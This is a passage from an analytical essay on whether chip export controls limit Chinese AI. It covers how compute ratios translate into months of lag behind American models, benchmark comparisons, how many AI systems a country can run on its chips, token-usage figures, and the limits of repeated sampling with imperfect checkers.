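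Pooling would also be technically difficult. Chips in a training run constantly exchange results. China's supply is a mix of Nvidia and Huawei chips, which use different software, and some of them are in rented data centres abroad. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, poorly documented and unstable. A national project that controlled 10% of the world's compute might therefore be able to use much less than that in one training run.

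### Why a country with few chips can still train a good model

Chinese developers may not need to pool their chips to produce a competitive model. Heim compares them to a factory, which needs only a few production lines to make one flagship product, although each unit costs more. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) includes the same comparison. Heim noted that even American companies used only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models. A Chinese developer can match an American training run by using a larger fraction of its chips, but that leaves fewer for experiments and users. A chip shortage also limits how many companies can compete at the frontier.

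Estimates of individual training runs support this argument. Researchers measure the size of a run by the number of calculations it takes, called floating-point operations (FLOP). Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Its estimates for two American models from 2025 are 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5 and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, although it labels both as speculative.

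If an H100 sustains 40% of its peak 16-bit speed, training Kimi K2.5 in three months would take about 1,900 H100s, GPT-5 about 21,000 and Grok 4 about 160,000. Even the Grok 4 run would have taken about 15% of the compute that Chinese firms legally owned at the end of 2025, although that compute was spread across many companies and different types of chips.

The shortage will matter more if training runs keep growing. The compute in frontier runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI, although data on the leading American models are sparse after early 2025. After two more years at that rate, a run like GPT-5's would need about 430,000 H100s for three months, and one like Grok 4's would need more than 3 million, which exceeds all the compute Chinese firms could use at the end of 2025. Heim also expected export controls to have more effect as clusters grew.

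### How to convert a compute ratio into a lag

Developers have found that results improve smoothly as they scale up training. Amodei illustrates this "scaling law" with invented numbers: a $1 million model might solve 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Each tenfold increase in spending yields roughly the same improvement, so the difference in quality between two models depends on the ratio of their compute.

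The ratio can be converted into a lag if both developers keep growing. Suppose the leader's effective compute, meaning its training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, grows by a factor of *g* each year. The follower grows at the same rate and uses equally good algorithms, but the leader always has *R* times as much training compute. The follower reaches the leader's present level once its own effective compute has grown by a factor of *R*. If that takes *L* years, then *g* to the power *L* equals *R*, which gives:

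lag in years = ln(*R*) ÷ ln(*g*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Training compute alone has grown four- to fivefold a year, so *g* = 5 roughly describes a world where algorithms don't improve. If better algorithms also triple the value of each chip every year, *g* is 15.

| Ratio of training compute (*R*) | Lag at *g* = 5 | Lag at *g* = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3 months | 2 months |
| 2 | 5 months | 3 months |
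| 5 | 12 months | 7 months |
| 10 | 17 months | 10 months |
| 20 | 22 months | 13 months |

A tenfold advantage in training compute is therefore worth about 1.4 years at *g* = 5, or 10 months at *g* = 15. Conversely, a lag of 7 months at *g* = 15 implies that the leader has about five times as much training compute. Each doubling of the ratio adds the same amount of time, about three months at *g* = 15, so even a very large advantage in chips may produce a lead of only about a year.

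The formula gives a lag of two to five months for the AI Futures Project's pooling scenario, close to the group's forecast of three to six months. The group also estimated that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies in 2025 and paid about 60% more for the same compute. By these estimates, American companies bought 6.4 times as much compute. If training runs differed by the same ratio, that would give American companies a lead of about eight months at *g* = 15.

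Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. Under the formula, this implies that effective compute grows only three- to tenfold a year. The essay also starts from the ratio of national compute totals, which is a poor guide to the size of any one training run.

The formula makes strong assumptions, including that both sides share algorithmic progress. This is plausible while researchers publish their methods and change employers. At *g* = 15, an improvement that doubles the value of compute lengthens the lag by three months if only the leader has it and shortens the lag by three months if only the follower does.

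It also assumes that both sides grow at the same rate. Suppose the follower starts with a tenth of the leader's training compute and increases it only 1.6-fold a year, roughly the growth of China's total supply in 2026 on one reading of the estimates. If its algorithms still improve threefold a year, it will need about 18 months to reach the leader's present level. A comparison with the leader's past models could still show a lag of only 10 months. Measured lags reflect past progress, so they understate how long a follower will need if growth in its chip supply is slowing.

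The formula also treats effective compute as the only thing that determines quality, and two American models provide a counterexample. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used more than seven times as much training compute as GPT-5, which came out a month later. At *g* = 15, the formula would put GPT-5 nine months behind. But GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch AI's benchmark index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), while Grok 4 scored 147. Either the speculative compute estimates are badly wrong, or how a developer uses its compute can outweigh a sevenfold difference in the amount.

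### Compute multipliers and DeepSeek-V3

Amodei calls an improvement in algorithms a "compute multiplier". A multiplier of 2 lets a developer achieve for $5 million what used to cost $10 million. He wrote that frontier companies regularly find small multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes medium ones of about 2, and very occasionally one of about 10. Companies usually spend the savings on training a better model, so these improvements have not reduced demand for chips.

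Amodei used this idea to argue that the low cost of DeepSeek-V3 was normal. DeepSeek's engineers had improved the key-value cache, where a model stores intermediate results to avoid recomputing them. They had also gone further than others with "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the model works on each piece of text. Amodei called these innovations genuine and impressive, but thought they were part of an existing trend.

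He guessed that better algorithms cut the cost of a given level of quality about fourfold a year. He therefore expected a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained in the first half of 2024, to cost a third or a quarter as much by January 2025. He also judged V3 to be worse than the leading American models by about a factor of two in compute, so a cost about eight times lower than Sonnet's would be on trend. DeepSeek reported a cost of about $6 million for V3, and Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's", so the actual difference was probably no larger than eightfold.

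Epoch AI estimates a similar ratio in training compute. It puts the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an estimate it marks as speculative, and DeepSeek-V3 at 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about an eighth as much.

But Amodei's conclusion depends heavily on his guess of fourfold progress a year. The only published figure he cited, from a 2020 paper by his own team, was 1.68-fold a year. At that rate, he should have expected V3 to cost about a third as much as Sonnet, and DeepSeek would have beaten the trend. A comparison with GPT-4 suggests that 1.68 is too low. V3 used about a sixth of GPT-4's training compute, yet its March 2025 version scored more than ten points higher on the ECI than GPT-4 had two years earlier. Just matching GPT-4 with a sixth of the compute after two years would imply progress of about 2.5-fold a year, so V3's higher score implies a faster rate.

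Amodei's judgment of V3's quality is also open to question. The March 2025 version of V3 scored 136.5 on the ECI, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's June 2024 version scored 130 and its October version 134. However, Amodei was writing about the original V3, two months before the update came out, and the margins of error for the updated V3 and the October Sonnet overlap. Still, if V3 was as good as Sonnet, DeepSeek had cut the compute requirement eightfold in less than a year, about twice as much as his trend predicted. DeepSeek may therefore have been somewhat ahead of the trend, although by much less than the reported $6 million cost led many people to think.

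### How far behind Chinese models are

According to Epoch AI, every model to set a new high on the ECI since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. At *g* = 15, a seven-month lag would mean that the leading American project had about five times as much training compute as the leading Chinese one. The lag ranged from 4 to 14 months, which would correspond to compute ratios from 2.5 to 24.

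Several other estimates compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with the best closed models. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but "open-weight" does not mean "Chinese", because OpenAI has released an open-weight model and Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed. In May 2026 Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI calculated how far open-weight models had lagged behind closed ones on the ECI since January. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index from the firm Artificial Analysis instead. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test in which models interpret photographs of furniture assembly.

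| Source | Models that trail | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | ECI | 7 months on average (range 4–14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models since January 2026 | ECI | 4 months on average |
| yaroslavvb | Z.ai's GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | Hacking tasks | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
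| Graylin | Chinese models, 2026 | Not stated | 2–3 months |

Graylin's figure is the lowest. He wrote that the gap between American and Chinese frontier models had once been 12 to 14 months, but he gave no method or source for either number, so his figure is weaker evidence than the measured lags.

AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill such as finding a vulnerability or breaking a code. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also tested whether models could carry out a whole attack on a simulated network without help. One attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gave this longer lag less weight because it had only a few simulated networks. It also thought that its setup made it slightly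 underestimate what open-weight models could do.

The measured lag also depends on how the researcher matches the models, because new models arrive at irregular intervals and rarely have identical scores. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the ECI in April 2026. The first American model with a higher score, Gemini 3 Pro, was released five months earlier, and GPT-5, which scored 150, was released more than eight months earlier. Matching to the next model above understates the lag and matching to the next model below overstates it, as scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* points out. scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line to each country's scores and compare the lines.

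Epoch AI reports that open-weight models trail the frontier by an average of four months and eight ECI points. These figures seem to conflict, because Epoch AI also reports that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, which makes eight points about seven months of progress. The difference in method may explain part of the conflict. The lag in months depends on when an earlier model first reached the open-weight model's level, while the gap in points measures how far ahead the best model is now. For example, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, level with a GPT model only 3.4 months older, but yaroslavvb notes that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already scored 60.

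Public benchmarks may also make the followers look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared public benchmarks with tests whose questions were private, and found that the public benchmarks understated the lag of open-weight models by almost a factor of two. Developers can't easily tune a model to questions they have never seen. However, private testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and poor hosting may lower the scores and exaggerate the difference. If the factor is right, a four-month lag on public tests could be closer to eight months.

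### Whether the lag followed the compute ratio

If compute determined how far Chinese models lag behind American ones, the lag should have grown in 2025. OpenAI more than quadrupled its compute that year, while China's share of legally owned chips fell. In January 2025, Amodei guessed that DeepSeek's reported 50,000 chips were within a factor of two or three of what major American companies had, and he expected the gap to grow greatly with the next generation of clusters. But Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI already had the equivalent of 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024, about eight times DeepSeek's reported total. DeepSeek would have needed the equivalent of more than 200,000 H100s a year later just to keep that ratio from rising.

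The lags measured in months have not clearly increased. AISI's estimate for hacking tasks fell from 6–10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had also described the gap between open and closed models as narrowing over two years, to 4–8 months. Epoch AI's estimate of the open-weight lag on the ECI rose slightly, from three months in an earlier analysis to four in the 2026 one.

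The gap in ECI points, by contrast, has grown. In January 2025 DeepSeek's R1 was about three points behind OpenAI's o1, and in July an Alibaba model was only two points behind Grok 4. By Epoch AI's scores, the best Chinese model was almost nine points behind in November, after Google released Gemini 3 Pro. In late April 2026, Kimi K2.6 was about eight points behind GPT-5.5 Pro. An increase from about three points to eight equals about four months of progress at the frontier. The formula would give roughly the same increase if the ratio of training compute had risen two- to threefold.

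These snapshots depend heavily on release dates, and each score has a margin of error of several points. The July gap of two points grew to five within two weeks, when OpenAI released GPT-5. Still, the scores suggest the American lead grew after mid-2025, as the compute argument predicts, but the hacking tests suggest it shrank.

The available estimates of training compute don't show whether the ratio between leading American and Chinese models rose, fell or stayed the same between 2024 and late 2025. For 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's estimated training compute was about 8 times that of DeepSeek-V3. For late 2025, GPT-5's was about 4 times that of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and 16 times that of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, even though these two Chinese models had almost the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI lists the training compute of most other leading American models from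 2025 as unknown.

The lag might stay short even if American developers were pulling ahead in total compute. Chinese developers could be giving a larger fraction of their chips to their best models, as Heim's factory argument suggests, or using American chips rented abroad. They could also be learning from American models. And training models to reason may still have been in the cheap early stage that Amodei described. Each of these would produce a similar lag, so we can't tell from the lags alone which mattered most.

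AISI warned that the shorter lag it measured did not predict whether open-weight models would match the newest American ones. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. The models it matched with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro all came out before those two. AISI and its American counterpart later tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at offensive hacking.

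## How compute limits the number of AI systems a country can run

If Chinese models trail American ones by only a few months, a shortage of chips may affect how many copies China can run more than how good its models are. Heim based his case on this point. In the version of his essay that RAND republished in May 2025, he compared AI "virtual employees" to remote colleagues nobody has met in person. He thought the United States could put roughly ten times as many of them to work as China, in fields from drug discovery to logistics and industrial robotics.

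Heim expected this advantage to compound. AI employees raise productivity, companies reinvest the gains, and a bigger AI industry spreads its fixed costs over more customers. But his argument depends on growth rates, which he did not give. If both countries reinvest the same share of their gains at the same return, their AI workforces grow at the same pace, and the larger stays ten times the size of the smaller. The ratio widens only if the larger workforce earns a higher return, which economies of scale might provide. Diminishing returns favor the smaller workforce, because a country with few AI workers can give them only the most valuable jobs. The tenfold figure was also too high, since the national shares Heim cited, 77% and 12%, give a ratio of 6.4.

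### Counting AI workers

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That makes it possible to put Heim's claim as a calculation:

AI workers = tokens per second the inference fleet can produce ÷ tokens per second one worker uses

The fleet's output in tokens per second is the number of chips, times the fraction that run inference, times the tokens each of those chips produces per second. A "worker" here is one stream of output that runs around the clock, and it doesn't equal any fixed number of human employees.

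DeepSeek-V4, released in April 2026, is a convenient example because it comes in a large version, V4-Pro, and a small one, V4-Flash. *DeepSeek-V4*, from the newsletter weijinresearch, gives the throughput of Huawei's Ascend 950DT as 388 tokens a second with V4-Pro and 4,722 with V4-Flash. The delay with V4-Pro is about 20 milliseconds. If that is the time between tokens, each user receives about 50 tokens a second. The table treats the throughput figures as output per chip, gives half the chips to inference and assumes that those chips are never idle.

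| Chips in the country | Model | AI workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | V4-Pro | 3.9 million |
| 10 million | V4-Pro | 39 million |
| 1 million | V4-Flash | 47 million |
| 10 million | V4-Flash | 472 million |

These totals only illustrate the arithmetic. If the throughput figures are for a server with several chips, every total shrinks by the same factor and the ratios between them stay the same.

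With the same model, ten times as many chips give ten times as many AI workers, as Heim argued. But a country with 1 million chips running V4-Flash gets more workers than a country with 10 million running V4-Pro. If the smaller model can do the job, switching to it increases the number of workers as much as having twelve times as many chips would. DeepSeek's prices for the two models differ by about the same ratio. Gizchina, a technology site, lists V4-Pro at $1.74 per million input tokens and V4-Flash at $0.14. The match may be partly luck, because those prices are for the text the model reads, not the text it writes.

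The amount of work done also depends on how many tokens a model needs for each task. A model that solves a problem in 2,000 tokens does three times as much work as one that needs 6,000, even if both count as the same number of workers.

### Why decode depends on memory

A model answers a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it reads the prompt and can process thousands of tokens at once. The chip therefore does many calculations with each model weight it fetches from memory, and its peak calculation speed limits how fast prefill runs. In the second stage, called decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. The chip has to fetch the weights again for every new token, so the speed of decode depends on memory bandwidth, the amount of data the memory can deliver each second.

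V4-Pro contains 1.6 trillion numbers, called parameters, but uses only 49 billion of them to process each token, according to AESOP Academy (2026). If each parameter takes up one byte, the chip must fetch 49 gigabytes from memory per token. *Escape Velocity*, from the analyst firm Futurum, estimates that the memory of Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 3.2 terabytes a second. That allows at most 65 tokens a second per chip when the chips serve a single user.

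The calculations are much less demanding. Each token requires one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 98 billion operations in total. A chip with half the peak speed of an H100 could do the calculations for about 10,000 tokens a second, so at 65 tokens a second its arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time.

Companies reduce this waste by batching, which means processing many users' requests together so that one read from memory serves several of them. Batching has limits because each user needs a separate key-value cache, the store of intermediate results described earlier, and the chip has to read that cache for every token. Long documents make the caches bigger, so fewer users fit on a chip. V4-Flash uses 13 billion parameters per token, according to the research firm TrendForce, about a quarter as many as V4-Pro. Its throughput is twelve times as high, probably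 because a smaller model leaves more memory free for caches, which allows bigger batches.

Better designs can also shrink the cache. DeepSeek reports that, when working with a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs a tenth as much cache and about a quarter as many calculations as its predecessor, V3.2. If so, up to ten times as many very long tasks fit in the same memory. That is a large gain for a country short of chips, but American developers can copy the idea because DeepSeek publishes its models.

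Operators also have to choose between speed and volume. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) treats prefill (reading the prompt) and decode (writing the reply) separately, and describes one decode setup for quick replies and another for high total output. A country can therefore run more AI workers if it accepts slower ones. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, lists processing requests in large batches among the ways Chinese companies have adapted to export controls. Another is to run prefill and decode on different chips, which lets a company use processors with slow arithmetic and fast memory for decode.

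### Whether the American advantage is smaller for inference

Nvidia's H20 has about 15% of the peak speed of an H200, but its memory delivers about 4 terabytes a second, compared with 4.8 for the H200 and 3.35 for the H100. An H20 is therefore about a seventh as fast as an H200 in prefill but can come close to matching it in decode.

Counting chips by memory bandwidth instead of peak speed narrows the American lead considerably. The 1.5 million H20s that China bought count as about 225,000 H100e by peak speed, but their memory bandwidth equals that of about 1.8 million H100s. Using the bandwidth figure in Epoch AI's ownership count raises China's legally owned total from 1.1 million to about 2.7 million. The five American hyperscalers then own a little over 5 times as much as China, rather than 13 times. The calculation assumes that bandwidth in American fleets has grown in line with peak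 speed, which is roughly true of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. It excludes smuggled and rented chips.

Erich Grunewald, who forecasts Chinese chip supply, found a similar difference for new purchases. He expected China to acquire the equivalent of about 320,000 Nvidia B300s for training in 2026 (90% range: 150,000 to 600,000), but about 670,000 for inference. If American companies bought 3.2 million B300s that year, they would add ten times as much training capacity as China but less than five times as much inference capacity. Both totals were probably too high, because he expected legally imported H200s to provide about 60% of the supply, and many of the H200s that Washington approved were still in Hong Kong when Nvidia stopped shipping them.

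The Institute for Progress estimated that Blackwell chips and H200s are nearly equal for many inference jobs, but that Blackwells are up to five times better at the jobs that suit them best. The newest American systems also come out ahead on Epoch AI's index for long agentic tasks, even if they deliver only half of the predicted output. The American advantage is therefore probably smaller than peak speed implies for chat and other short jobs, but it may be as large or larger for long tasks with a lot of text in memory. Heim's virtual employees would mostly do long tasks, so the H20 weakens his argument less than the bandwidth figures alone suggest.

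### What token counts show

China's official figures for token use are large and growing very fast, but if compute limited the number of AI workers as strictly as the formula implies, China should produce far fewer tokens than the United States. Liu Liehong, who heads the National Data Administration, said daily use rose from 100 billion tokens in early 2024 to 100 trillion at the end of 2025 and more than 140 trillion in March 2026. Zhang (2026), in *China's AI token usage jumps over 1,000-fold in two years*, adds that no independent data were available to check this. TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) gives more than 500 trillion for June.

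The figures are hard to reconcile. ByteDance's assistant Doubao alone used more than 120 trillion tokens a day by March, according to industry data cited by the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). That would leave only about 20 trillion for all other Chinese companies combined, including Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek. New chips also do little to explain the jump to 500 trillion. Token use would have risen fivefold in the first half of 2026, while China's official compute total rose by about 37%, from 1,590 exaflops to the 2,185 that Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026) reports. Either the two token figures measure different things, or most of the growth came from smaller models, better software and chips that had been idle.

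The throughput figures for V4 also suggest that few of these tokens are the output of large models. A rate of 500 trillion tokens a day is 5.8 billion a second. Generating them all with V4-Pro would take about 15 million Ascend 950DTs, and China has far fewer chips than that. V4-Flash would need 1.2 million. The official count probably includes text that models read, which takes much less compute per token than writing it. Agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps, read a great deal. TechNode describes them as repeatedly retrieving information, reading context and processing feedback.

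The United States has no official series to compare with this one. Many reports instead use data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models. Chinese models' share of its traffic rose from about 20% in June 2025 to 48% a year later, according to Bloomberg figures cited by the asset manager Evli. For the week of 23–29 November 2026, EconoTimes' *China's AI Models Record 165.94 Trillion Token Calls as Global Volume Rises* (2026) reports 165.94 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 13.94 trillion for American ones, and describes this as China's 31st straight weekly lead. The length of that streak matches OpenRouter's data. Xinhua reported in August that Chinese models had led there for 13 straight weeks up to 26 July, and another 18 weeks had passed by 29 November.

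The twelvefold Chinese lead on OpenRouter does not necessarily refute Heim. The 165.94 trillion tokens a week come to about 24 trillion a day, less than a fifth of the official Chinese total for March. OpenRouter also misses people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly and developers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. It classifies tokens by the nationality of the model's developer, and the chips that process them may be in any country.

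### Too few chips or too few paying customers

A shortage of chips or of paying customers would keep a country's AI output low, but the signs differ. Companies short of chips turn customers away, raise prices and leave few good chips idle, while companies short of customers cut prices and have unused capacity.

Chinese developers showed signs of a chip shortage in 2026. Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscribers within days of releasing Kimi K3 in July. The Korea Times' *Kimi K3 developer suspends new subscriptions amid compute constraints* (2026) quotes the company as writing, "Our GPUs are feeling it." Many users found the model noticeably slower than the best American ones. According to the South China Morning Post, DeepSeek warned when it released V4 that throughput problems would last until the second half of the year, when Huawei's Ascend 950PR systems would ship in quantity.

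Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, also limited subscriptions to its coding service. It reopened them on 31 July after expanding its data centres. 吕 (2026) reports in *扩建算力数据中心后，智谱GLM Coding Plan开放订阅* that the company had built a one-gigawatt site that uses only Chinese chips. Zhipu then raised its prices, and the middle tier went from 149 yuan a month to 538 (about $22 to $79), according to Ma (2026) in *Chinese AI firm opens online store to sell coding subscriptions*. Many customers were clearly willing to pay, since Zhipu's revenue rose about 400% in the first half of 2026.

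None of these cases is conclusive. A popular launch can overwhelm any company's servers for a few days, and Zhipu may have charged more partly because its new model was better. Hardware prices are stronger evidence. The price of an Ascend 910C rose from 90,000 yuan to more than 110,000 during the year because high-bandwidth memory was scarce, according to TechCentral.ie's *Prices of Chinese AI chips soar due to shortage of HBM memory*. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that a rack of Nvidia B300s reached $2.8 million on the black market. Companies without customers would not bid chip prices up this far. *China's AI data center token costs hinge on access to advanced GPUs* (Huang, 2026) cites an analysis that calls restricted access to high-end chips the main cost burden on Chinese AI.

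Yet some Chinese chips are idle. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) describes a shortage of advanced chips alongside unused lower- and mid-tier ones. The causes include incompatible software and poor matching of supply with demand. China's industry ministry put the utilisation of the country's computing facilities at 71.4% in June 2026, much higher than the 10–30% that ChinaTalk's analyst assumed for AI chips. The two figures may not measure the same thing, since a facility can count a chip as used when a customer has only reserved it. Idle chips of this kind mean that a national total in H100e overstates how many AI workers China can run, but they don't show that demand is weak.

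Low revenue suggests that Chinese AI firms also face weak demand. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. The exact ratio is uncertain because the American total mixes two accounting standards. According to Epoch AI, when customers buy through a cloud company, Anthropic reports the full price and OpenAI reports only its cut.

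The six leading Chinese AI firms earned 10% as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, and compute alone can't account for that gap. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 2.9 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. Chinese firms had about 1.8 million, or up to 2.8 million with rented chips. Even if the six leading firms controlled only half of the 1.8 million, they had about 30% as much compute as the two American companies.

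Part of the explanation is how Chinese companies sell AI. Bamboo Works' *Where China's AI models really make money* describes a market built on cloud services, project contracts and free or cheap access, while foreign companies rely more on subscriptions and pay-per-token sales. A free user uses as much chip time as a paying one, so a company can run out of chips and still earn little. Model quality probably matters too, because customers pay more for the best model when a mistake is expensive. The compounding Heim describes depends on reinvesting revenue in chips, and companies that give AI away have less to reinvest.

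### Adoption, advertising and open models

Chips benefit an economy only when people find uses for them, and China is good at this. Global Times' *China’s daily AI token use surges to 140 trillion* (2026) cites an official report of more than 700 million generative AI users in June 2026, over half the population, and of AI use at more than 30% of larger manufacturers. Most of this work doesn't require the best model. Alex Yao of JPMorgan argues in the South China Morning Post's *China’s AI ‘hundred model’ war shifts to enterprise value, JPMorgan says* that the gap in model quality isn't decisive for business in China, partly because customers there can't get American models. The founder of a Chinese education company told AFP that the chip controls had barely affected firms that build AI into their products, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI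 labs*.

Chinese companies could get as much economic benefit from fewer AI workers if they used each one better. Heim's argument depends on American companies finding profitable work for the extra copies, and owning the chips doesn't guarantee that. But a user count doesn't measure how much work the AI does. Someone who asks a chatbot two questions a day counts the same as an engineer whose agents run all night. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026) attributes the growth in token use to the shift from simple answers to agents that perform tasks. If that shift continues, wide adoption will make a chip shortage worse, because each user will need more compute.

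Some chips never run AI workers. Meta, Google and ByteDance use part of their fleets to choose advertisements and recommend videos, and outsiders don't know how large that part is. If these uses took 40% of American chips and 20% of Chinese ones, a tenfold American advantage would shrink to 7.5-fold. If the percentages were reversed, it would grow to about 13-fold. The recommendation business is large in both countries, so the net effect may be small, but nobody has published the numbers needed to check.

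Open-weight models also complicate the count of AI systems a country can run, because Chinese models can run on chips in other countries. Chinese officials say that users have downloaded the country's open models more than 10 billion times, and Fortune (2026) reports that American start-ups and Fortune 500 companies have begun to use Chinese models to control their AI spending. A developer short of chips can therefore reach customers worldwide by letting other companies run its model.

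When an American company runs GLM-5.2 on American chips, however, the system adds to the American AI workforce. The company keeps the output, and the owner of the chips collects the rent. A good open model from China therefore helps most in countries that have chips to run it on. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute made a narrower claim than Heim's, writing that denying Chinese companies advanced hardware "degrades their ability to directly serve AI to global publics". The OpenRouter figures show that these companies' models can still spread without that hardware, but the companies lose much of the revenue and control over who gets access.

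## When many copies of a weaker model can replace a stronger one

Ten times as many copies of a model can translate ten times as many documents, so for routine work, running more copies makes up for a slightly worse model. The case for model quality depends on tasks that only the best model can do. A country with the only model able to prove an important theorem or design a working drug can get results that more copies of weaker models may never produce. If the most valuable tasks are of this kind, Heim's count of AI workers is the wrong measure of a country's lead.

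Whether many copies of a weaker model can replace a stronger one depends on how often the weaker model succeeds by chance and whether anyone can identify the successful attempts.

### What repeated attempts can achieve

A language model picks its words partly at random, so two attempts at the same problem can end differently. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* attempts all fail with that probability multiplied by itself *k* times. This gives:

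chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A fleet that makes 230 attempts at a task has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once, even if the model has only a 1% chance per attempt and looks useless in an ordinary test.

| Chance per attempt | Chance with 10 attempts | Attempts needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 4 |
| 10% | 65% | 22 |
| 1% | 10% | 230 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2,300 |
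| 0.01% | 0.1% | 23,000 |

The middle column shows the effect of a tenfold compute advantage if every attempt uses the same amount of compute. With ten attempts, a model that succeeds 10% of the time can match a rival's model that succeeds 65% of the time in one attempt, but a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts still fails 99% of the time.

The United States didn't have to choose between more chips and better models in 2026, because it had both. China would have had to run its weaker models more times to make up for their lower quality, and it had fewer chips to run them on. Running a weaker model many times would matter most to the United States if a Chinese developer took the lead in quality.

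Extra attempts aren't always the best use of compute. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compared one long attempt with ten short ones that used the same total compute, and counted a task as solved if any attempt was right. Ten short attempts raised the average success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of expert-level questions. The gain was only three percentage points on both FrontierMath, which consists of very hard mathematics problems, and a benchmark of software repairs. Newer models gained less, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts, although that test had only twelve problems.

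### Why the formula is often too optimistic

The formula uses the chance of success on a single problem, and substituting an average over many problems can be very misleading. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. Its average solve rate on a set of 128 maths problems was 27%. If the problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them within ten attempts. The solve rates for the individual problems imply only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

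The attempts on those 44 problems probably all fail because the model lacks some idea that running it again doesn't supply. Switching to another model may not help much, since Gemma-7B tended to get stuck on the same problems. Stronger models also repeat themselves. In one of McFadyen and colleagues' experiments, models were told after each attempted software repair whether it was correct. They still failed in 31% of runs, almost always because they kept submitting essentially the same answer, and hardly ever because they ran out of compute.

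Repeated sampling also helps little if nobody can pick out the correct answer. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an early study of the technique, compared how often a model produces a correct answer with how often practical methods select it. Iyengar used the study's data to show that the small Llama model produced at least one correct answer to 98% of the maths problems, but its most common answer was right only about 43% of the time.

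Iyengar also derives the limit that an imperfect checker imposes. Suppose the checker accepts a correct answer with probability *t* and a wrong one with probability *f*, and the developer submits one of the accepted answers at random. As the number of attempts grows, the chance of submitting a correct answer approaches:

(p × t) ÷ (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

If the model with a 1% chance of success per attempt is paired with a checker that accepts every correct answer and 1% of the wrong ones, about half of the accepted answers will be wrong. More attempts therefore can't raise the chance of selecting a correct answer above about 50%.

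Bad checking can hurt weaker models more than stronger ones. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found that weaker models were more likely to write faulty code that passed the tests on simple programming tasks. Some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o with any number of attempts. When accepting faulty code did harm, the best number of attempts was often below ten, because each further attempt was another chance to accept a bad program. The models are old and the size of the effect may have changed, but more compute still can't fix a checker that accepts wrong answers.

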